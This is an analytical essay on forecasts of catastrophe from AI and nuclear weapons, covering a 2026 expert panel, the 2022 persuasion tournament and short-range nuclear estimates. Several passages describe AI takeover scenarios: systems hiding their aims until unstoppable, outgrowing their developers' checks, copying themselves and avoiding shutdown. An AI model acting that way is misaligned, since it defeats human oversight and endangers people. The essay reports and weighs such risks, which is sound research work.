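The Forecasting Research Institute, which co-ran the 2024 nuclear survey, set up a panel in 2025 to collect more precise forecasts about AI. Its 339 members come from industry, universities and policy work, and receive new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The specialists in the 2024 nuclear survey spent about 7.5 hours on two questionnaires, so the AI panel's members probably think less about each question.

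The ninth round, or Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its central question, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was how likely it is that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period will die by the end of it in a catastrophe that AI directly causes. Panellists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' overall medians, which do not assume either scenario.

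| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year 2031–2050 | Per year 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.067% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The yearly figures assume that risk is constant within each interval but can differ between intervals. In the rapid scenario, for example, a world that has avoided catastrophe through the end of 2030 has a 0.95/0.99, or 96%, chance of avoiding it through the end of 2050. Spreading the remaining 4% over 20 years gives 0.21% a year. The first interval is four and a half years because the panel answered in the middle of 2026.

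The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times higher, so the experts think rapid progress would both raise the risk and bring it forward. In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk is highest before 2031 and halves after 2050, perhaps because the experts expect people to have learned to manage very capable AI after living with it for a quarter of a century.

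Even over these shorter intervals, the annual probabilities are averages. In September 2026, the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, or an average of about 0.14% for each year after the first. If the experts expect a similar rise, their average of 0.067% a year overstates the risk they expect in 2027 and understates it for 2030. The models' estimates are weak evidence about the risk itself. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark by July, but accuracy on questions that resolve is little evidence of accuracy about an event that has never happened.

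Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into imposing safeguards before a disaster that large could happen. This argument is stronger for failures that build up visibly, such as errors in power grids, than for an AI system that conceals its aims until nobody can stop it.

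### Which scenario 2026 resembles

The panel's previous round gives some indication of which of these two very different scenarios is closer to the truth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system completes 80% of the time. When the round opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

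Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

For work done on a computer, AI in 2026 seems much closer to the path of the rapid scenario than the slow one, since a system that can finish a three-hour programming task by itself is already more than an assistant. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks by 2030, and software tests provide little evidence about robots. The most likely outcome may fit neither scenario, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others.

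The overall medians show roughly how much weight the experts gave to rapid progress. If there were only two scenarios, the overall forecast should be their average, weighted by the probability of each. For 2050, with w as the weight on rapid progress, this means

5w + 1(1 − w) = 2

which makes w 25%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030 and 38% for 2100. It is only a rough guide, because medians do not average exactly and the panel had considered a moderate scenario as well in 2025. In that earlier exercise, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would eventually judge the rapid scenario the best match for 2030, and 28% the slow one. The institute at first reported these as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected the report after readers objected. A scenario can be the best match of three without being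 a good one.

If events since then justify giving rapid progress a weight of one half, the overall forecasts rise to about 0.5% by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. The yearly risk would then be about 0.12% until 2030 and slightly more over the following 20 years, which is less than double the experts' own figures. Being wrong about the speed of AI progress therefore affects the final number less than the choice of whose opinion to trust about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

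### Smaller disasters

Wave 9 also included a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability and the median superforecaster 70%. The public's median was only 35%, whereas in the 2024 nuclear survey the public gave higher forecasts than the specialists.

Assuming that such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. All three points correspond to a risk of 3% to 4% a year, so the experts seem to expect major accidents at a fairly steady rate. They most often had in mind cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI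 as a weapon.

Few major harm events would kill anywhere near a tenth of humanity. The panel's median forecasts for 2050 are 62% for a major harm event and 2% for an AI catastrophe on that larger scale. Any such catastrophe would also count as a major harm event, so the medians imply that only about 3% (2/62) of the futures with a major harm event also contain the larger catastrophe. Major harm events may happen often enough for researchers to check the accuracy of the panel's forecasts, which they won't be able to do with the 2% forecast.

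The panel's results also seem inconsistent with the Delphi study. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, while the panel gave 16% to any major harm event by 2031, even though both thresholds include $100 billion of damage and the panel's requires far fewer deaths. The two results may still be compatible, because the Delphi scale also counts intangible losses and its figures are means. The Delphi method may also have produced higher estimates by taking experts through a long list of risks and asking about the worst level of each.

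### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The panel also estimated the probability that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' overall median for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 10%, compared with 5% for AI alone. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. The median share was about 67% assuming rapid progress and about 30% assuming slow progress.

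Subtracting AI's part from the total gives the estimated risk from all other causes, which is 5% in the rapid scenario and 5% overall. If AI accounts for 2% in the slow scenario and that is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7%. The experts therefore seem to expect about the same danger from nuclear war, pandemics and other causes whether AI advances slowly or rapidly. That would make sense if they think AI's effects on those dangers cancel out, or if they count a war or pandemic that AI brings about as an AI catastrophe. The panellists' explanations partly support the second reason. Those who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the remaining dangers as substantial, separate risks.

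The AI experts gave 5% to all other causes combined, including nuclear war and pandemics, which is less than the nuclear specialists in the 2022 tournament gave to nuclear war alone. Those specialists put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 8%. Replacing the AI experts' 5% with 8% would cut AI's share in the rapid scenario from about 67% to about 56%, even before adding anything for pandemics. The AI experts may overrate the risk from the subject they know best, as the Korea specialists in the 2024 survey may have. However, 57.5% of the panel's experts in the previous round expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so the panel is not made up mainly of pessimists.

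### What a single person's number adds

The highest prominent estimates come from individuals. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects both remarks, and neither specifies a time period. Bengio's 20% would be 2.2% a year if it covered ten years, but 0.29% a year if it covered the rest of the century. It is also unclear what outcome the estimates refer to. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a later 25% estimate by Amodei as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, although a disaster on the scale of civilisation could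 leave most people alive.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, later led AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

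Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and an ordinary person or even a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the American military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes this definition from a lecture in Toronto. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but his definition does not require deaths.

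Paul Christiano's forecast of a 50% chance of AI takeover within three years works out to about 21% a year if the risk is constant. He gives only 10% for the first year, so if the two forecasts rest on the same assumptions, the risk would have to be about 25% in each of the next two years. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, his 10% implies that one built in that year would have about a 30% chance of taking over by the end of the year.

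His yearly figure is about 45 times the panel's figure for the rapid scenario and 150 times its overall figure. Some of the gap comes from the threshold of a tenth of humanity killed, because many people might survive a takeover. But even if only half of all takeovers killed that many, his figure would still be more than 20 times the panel's for the rapid scenario. Most of the disagreement must be about how soon AI could overpower people and how likely it is to try.

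If 339 experts all gave the panel's overall figure of 0.067% a year and Christiano gave 10%, adding his estimate would raise the mean by more than 40% but leave the median unchanged. Newspapers also prefer striking numbers, and few would cover a lecture by an equally qualified researcher who put the risk at one in 10,000. Individuals' published estimates are therefore a poor sample of expert opinion.

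Christiano supports his estimate with an argument that others can examine. He describes a concrete sequence in which AI systems speed up AI research, outgrow their developers' ability to check them and become too capable for people to resist, and he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such systems under control. Readers who reject his number can say which part of the sequence they doubt. A panel median doesn't represent a single argument like this, because panelists above and below it may have opposite reasons for their estimates.

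His dates also make his forecast slightly easier to test than the panel's. A year without a takeover would favour an estimate of 0.22% over Christiano's by only 1.1 to one. Three years without one would favour the lower rate by about two to one, provided that the companies had taken no proactive steps. If they do take such steps, his 50% estimate no longer applies, and the absence of a takeover could mean either that he was wrong or that people heeded his warning.

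## The 2022 tournament that asked about both risks

The 2024 nuclear survey and the 2026 AI panel used different questions and different respondents, so their results may differ because of the wording or the respondents rather than the risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids part of this problem because the same 169 people answered matching questions about both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. For each risk, participants estimated the probability that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the probability that it would cause human extinction. Eighty-nine were superforecasters and 80 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

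### Four stages and two kinds of reward

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organisers describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts on their own, without seeing anyone else's. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and together wrote more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as AI progress.

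Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts, as measured by a proper scoring rule. Few people would think harder about a forecast to 2100 for a small payment in 78 years, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, earning rewards if their predictions came close.

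Rewarding people for predicting another group's forecasts is meant to make them reason carefully about the question, if they expect that group to do the same and cannot see its answers. This fails when people know that their own view is unusual. A participant who put the risk from AI at 30% but knew that most superforecasters put it near 1% would earn the reward by predicting 1%. The organisers did not reward or penalise participants' own long-range forecasts, and the tournament's published medians come mostly from these unrewarded forecasts.

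Karger and his colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public. A third forecast without a reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being accurate, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unrewarded group. But the answers to these questions were known soon afterwards, and superforecasters have a record of getting such questions right, so the experiment cannot show that matching superforecasters makes forecasts about 2100 more accurate.

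### The medians

The Forecasting Research Institute published the final nuclear forecasts, and Hadshar the final AI forecasts.

| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
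| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | 13 nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. These forecasts are compatible because they imply that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives a rough estimate of that chance, which is under 2% for nuclear catastrophes and about 18% for AI catastrophes. The same calculation for the experts gives about 7% and 25%.

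In the expert rows, nuclear experts estimated the nuclear risk and AI experts estimated the AI risk, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The AI experts' 12% may exceed the nuclear experts' 8% because AI is more dangerous, or because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. The 8% also comes from only 13 nuclear experts, but 45 experts in other fields gave nuclear catastrophe the same 8%, and 15 specialists in existential risk gave it 7.24%.

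The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe, and the experts thought it was about three times as likely. If the risk is constant within each period, the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts convert to about 0.06% a year through 2030, 0.07% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.04% after that. Their AI forecasts convert to 0.001%, 0.04% and 0.03% a year over the same periods, so they stay below the nuclear ones throughout. The AI experts' figure rises from 0.04% a year through 2030 to 0.24% from 2031 to 2050, when the nuclear experts' figure is 0.12%. Converting the forecasts for 2100 directly into a yearly figure would hide the fact that the experts' AI risk overtakes their nuclear risk after 2030.

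### Who took part, and how the question looked

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. The organisers wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, asked their contacts to pass the invitation on, and chose from about 500 applicants. A commenter on Hadshar's article noted that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest dangers. Selection could also have lowered the experts' figures, because the most worried specialists may have been too busy to join a four-month project. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' medians are too high to represent superforecasters in general.

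The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical median estimates for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. For natural causes, both groups could base their estimates on the geological record.

How a question presents small probabilities can affect the answers far more than who is asked. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public about extinction by 2100, and the medians were 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. They then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest events on the list, several people picked the lowest number available, so at least some meant "very unlikely" and had no particular figure in mind. By 2024 nobody had tried the list on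 the superforecasters or the experts.

If professionals react even slightly like the public, the tournament's extinction figures could be many times too high. The comparison between risks may be more reliable than the figures themselves, because the public's estimate for AI fell 600,000-fold while AI's share of the total rose only from two-fifths to a half.

### Why the nuclear forecasts differ

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, but the participants could not agree on one for nuclear war. Most said it was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. A few excluded the Second World War as exceptional and also arrived at zero. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that such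 choices could change the answer tenfold or more.

A rate of one nuclear attack every 77 years implies about one more by 2100. To reach the superforecasters' 4%, one attack in 25 would have to escalate into a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The nuclear experts' 8% would require one in 12. Forecasters who started from a base rate of zero had to estimate the probability another way. Some used the rule of three, and others worked from the Cold War's near misses, as Lundgren did. Those with higher forecasts gave the near misses more weight.

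Participants also argued about timing. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months before the tournament opened, and participants most often mentioned a Russian nuclear strike after a defeat there or a threat to Vladimir Putin's rule. Some thought the period to the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous, while others said this view gave too much weight to the latest news. The superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and a 4% chance by 2030. They gave a 0.5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, which implies that about one in eight attacks that killed more than 1,000 people would escalate that far.

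Killing a tenth of humanity would take either a great many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Many participants therefore ruled out terrorists, who could hardly acquire hundreds of warheads. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The doubters noted that nobody has been able to test the models, that volcanic eruptions may be a poor guide to soot from burning cities, and that many nuclear winter researchers had campaigned for arms control. One team replied that the research might have led to the campaigning rather than the other way around.

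Scientists also disagree, mainly about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would reach the stratosphere, above the rain that washes soot out of the air. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, and a large one between India and Pakistan more than two billion. They assumed the amounts of soot in the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory had modelled the fires from a smaller exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the climate much. Critics replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel. The National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the harvests.

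If Xia and colleagues are right, a full-scale war would pass the 10% threshold several times over. If nuclear winter is mild, the result would depend on how many cities the two sides attacked. Even five billion deaths would fall short of extinction, leaving about three billion people alive, some of them in the Southern Hemisphere or on remote islands that nobody would target. The experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

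### Whether AI has the means

Nuclear weapons can kill hundreds of millions of people, and participants argued about whether anyone would use them on that scale. For AI, they also argued about whether it could kill that many. Those who thought it could listed engineered diseases, self-replicating machines, attacks on supply chains, nuclear weapons under AI control and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. They added that an AI system might improve itself until it could use such means, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

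The sceptics answered that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would fight back with their full military strength, and that AI would strengthen defences as well as attacks. One team pointed to the two million people who live in the Sahara, and to isolated tribes with perhaps ten thousand members who need nothing from the rest of the world. Even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good argument against the population falling below 5,000, but it is almost irrelevant to the 10% threshold, because a disease could kill one person in ten without reaching the Sahara.

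Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI the necessary control. Some saw no reason to give an AI system access to nuclear weapons, because its speed would add little and a misread sensor could be disastrous. Others replied that armed forces would be tempted to do so because they want faster decisions in a suspected attack. The tournament did not ask about a future in which AI takes lasting control without killing many people, so its AI figures leave out an outcome that Carlsmith's estimate includes.

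The two groups differed much more about the consequences of advanced AI than about its timing, so timing explains less of their disagreement than one might expect. The median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

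A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was six times the superforecasters' figure.

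These answers are hard to reconcile. If AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% risk and the total risk is 0.225%, then the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. Yet the superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060. They may have thought replacing all human labour was much harder than meeting the list of abilities, or they may not have checked their answers against each other.

### Where participants would spend money

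The organisers asked participants before and after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share in almost every case. The exception was the superforecasters' second answer on the $50 billion, in which they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

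The superforecasters ranked nuclear catastrophe as more likely but still gave the next dollar to AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. Governments had been working on nuclear risk for decades, while few people worked on making AI safe in 2022, so an extra researcher might achieve more there. The $50 billion question removes that difference by assuming that nobody has spent anything, and the superforecasters changed their order on that question. Their concern about extinction could also explain the choice, since they thought AI was more likely to cause it. Either way, someone can't decide where to send money from the probabilities of catastrophe alone.

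### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce forecasts both groups could accept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how this failed. Forecasts changed most on extinction from AI by 2100, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The participants' arguments may explain little of even this change, because more experts than superforecasters dropped out during the tournament and both groups were following the news about AI.

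Karger watched some debates in which participants pointed out facts that others had missed, and some that reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing. Sometimes an expert would cite the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by a reader of Hadshar, thought that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions and that it had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. He found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

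Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for why participants did not move towards each other, as people weighing the evidence impartially should have. They may have looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions so distant that nobody would ever show them to be wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

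That overestimate lowered their scores under reciprocal scoring. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts, and extinction at 0.24%, compared with 3%. That fifth was only five people, so the result is weak evidence. The superforecasters' higher scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. And, as in the 2024 nuclear survey, people with unusual views may misjudge the group simply because their views are unusual.

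### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project in April and May 2023 to find out whether more time and a single subject would help. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, reading, writing, arguing by video and questioning outside experts.

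The worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments in the project were not the reason. Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

Participants also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR or a similar AI evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the top questions would on average close the gap by only 1.2 points. This average can be small even when an unlikely event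 would change estimates a lot, as with the sceptics' tenfold increase. The project tested events one at a time, so it could not show how several surprises in the same direction would change estimates.

The two sides agreed on far more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low human well-being. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

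A 30% risk spread evenly over 1,000 years is about 0.036% a year, or 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% is far below that, partly because the longer forecast covered a wider range of bad outcomes and partly because they expected most of the danger after 2100. The two groups' forecasts also reflected a broader disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory, whereas the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. If the sceptics had expected the same danger a few centuries earlier, their forecast would have been much closer to the worried group's, even with no change in how dangerous they thought AI was.

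### The first 38 results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

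| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but this assumes the results were independent. They all came from the same surge in language models' abilities, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

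Overall, experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters on questions in their own fields, partly because the experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology as much as special insight.

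The organisers had hoped these scores would show whose view of the distant future to trust. But accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-range risk, so the scores give no basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3%.

They do, however, undermine an assumption behind the AI figures, particularly those for 2030. The superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave 9%. If nearly all the danger before 2031 depends on AGI, the superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe implies that AGI would carry a 1% risk if it arrived. Someone who still thought AGI would carry that risk, but now gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, would put an AI catastrophe at 0.5%. That equals the superforecasters'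 figure for nuclear weapons, so the fifty-fold gap between the two risks in 2030 would disappear.

The superforecasters' ranking for 2100 is almost as easy to reverse. Their AI catastrophe figure would exceed their nuclear figure if it rose by a factor of 1.9, and their extinction estimate had more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. A rise like that would also strengthen their view that AI is the more likely cause of extinction. But the superforecasters may not accept this reasoning. The organisers called back a few participants in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not want to change their forecasts.

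Faster progress does not automatically justify the AI experts' higher figures either. The 2026 panel of AI experts had seen that progress, yet its medians for the same outcome by 2100 were 5% overall and 10% assuming rapid progress, both below the tournament experts' 12%. The 30 AI experts of 2022 were probably more accurate about how quickly AI would improve, and probably more worried than AI experts in general about what would follow.

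## Short-range forecasts by teams and platforms

Most of the tournament's headline forecasts ran to 2100, so getting a yearly figure from them means guessing how the danger changes over 78 years. Forecasts for the next month, year or decade avoid most of that guesswork. Small teams and online platforms have made many such forecasts about nuclear weapons, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and fewer about AI.

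### Three opinions averaged into 0.38% a year

Luisa Rodriguez's estimate for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), made before the invasion, became a benchmark for later ones. She combined three annual probabilities of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The first, 0.9%, came from Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model. The second, 0.24%, is the annual equivalent of the 4.72% chance over 20 years that experts gave in a 2015 PS21 poll.

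The third came from superforecasters at the company Good Judgment Inc. In 2018 they gave a 1% chance that a state would kill someone in a nuclear attack before 2021, and a 3% chance that, if so, somebody would die in Russia. Rodriguez multiplied the two and got 0.03%, or about 0.01% a year. Her final estimate is the mean:

(0.9% + 0.24% + 0.01%) / 3 = 0.38%

The geometric mean of odds would be 0.13%. Both averages combine conflicting opinions. Barrett and colleagues' figure covers only false alarms, yet it is the highest of the three and makes up almost four-fifths of the total. Rodriguez used their median, and using their mean of 2% would have doubled her result to 0.75%. She warned that her figures were "deceptively precise". She put the risk of nuclear war anywhere in the world at about 1.1% a year.

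### Thirteen professionals in March 2022

Metaculus is a website that collects and scores probability forecasts. Soon after the invasion, it recruited 13 of its best forecasters, most of them from the top 2% by score, to answer eight questions about the rest of 2022. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives 0.35% as their median probability of a full-scale nuclear exchange, in which each side launches at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. The forecasts date from 24 March, with 282 days of the year left, so the annual probability is about 0.45% if the risk is constant.

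The same forecasters gave a 2% chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill anyone outside Russia. The two medians imply that about one such attack in six would be part of a full-scale war. The forecasters thought a false alarm was more likely than deliberate escalation to start that war. They started from two serious incidents in 50 years, the Petrov alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which is a rate of 4% a year. If false alarms made up the whole 0.45%, about one incident in nine would have to end in war. Barrett and colleagues had assumed that one in three would, even in quiet times.

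The website did not accept forecasts below 1% on the other seven questions. The median forecasts for a detonation in Ukraine, in the United States or in another NATO country were all 1%, and many of the forecasters believed the true probability was lower. Treating these medians as actual estimates of 1% would overstate the risk by an unknown amount.

### From a clash to a strike on London

In the same month, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting team that had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell contest, tried to work out whether people should leave London. Five members and three outside forecasters estimated the probability of each step in a four-step chain. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist who had worked on the New START treaty for the US Senate, then published his own figures for comparison.

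| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month, killing someone | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| London is hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| A well-informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still there dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

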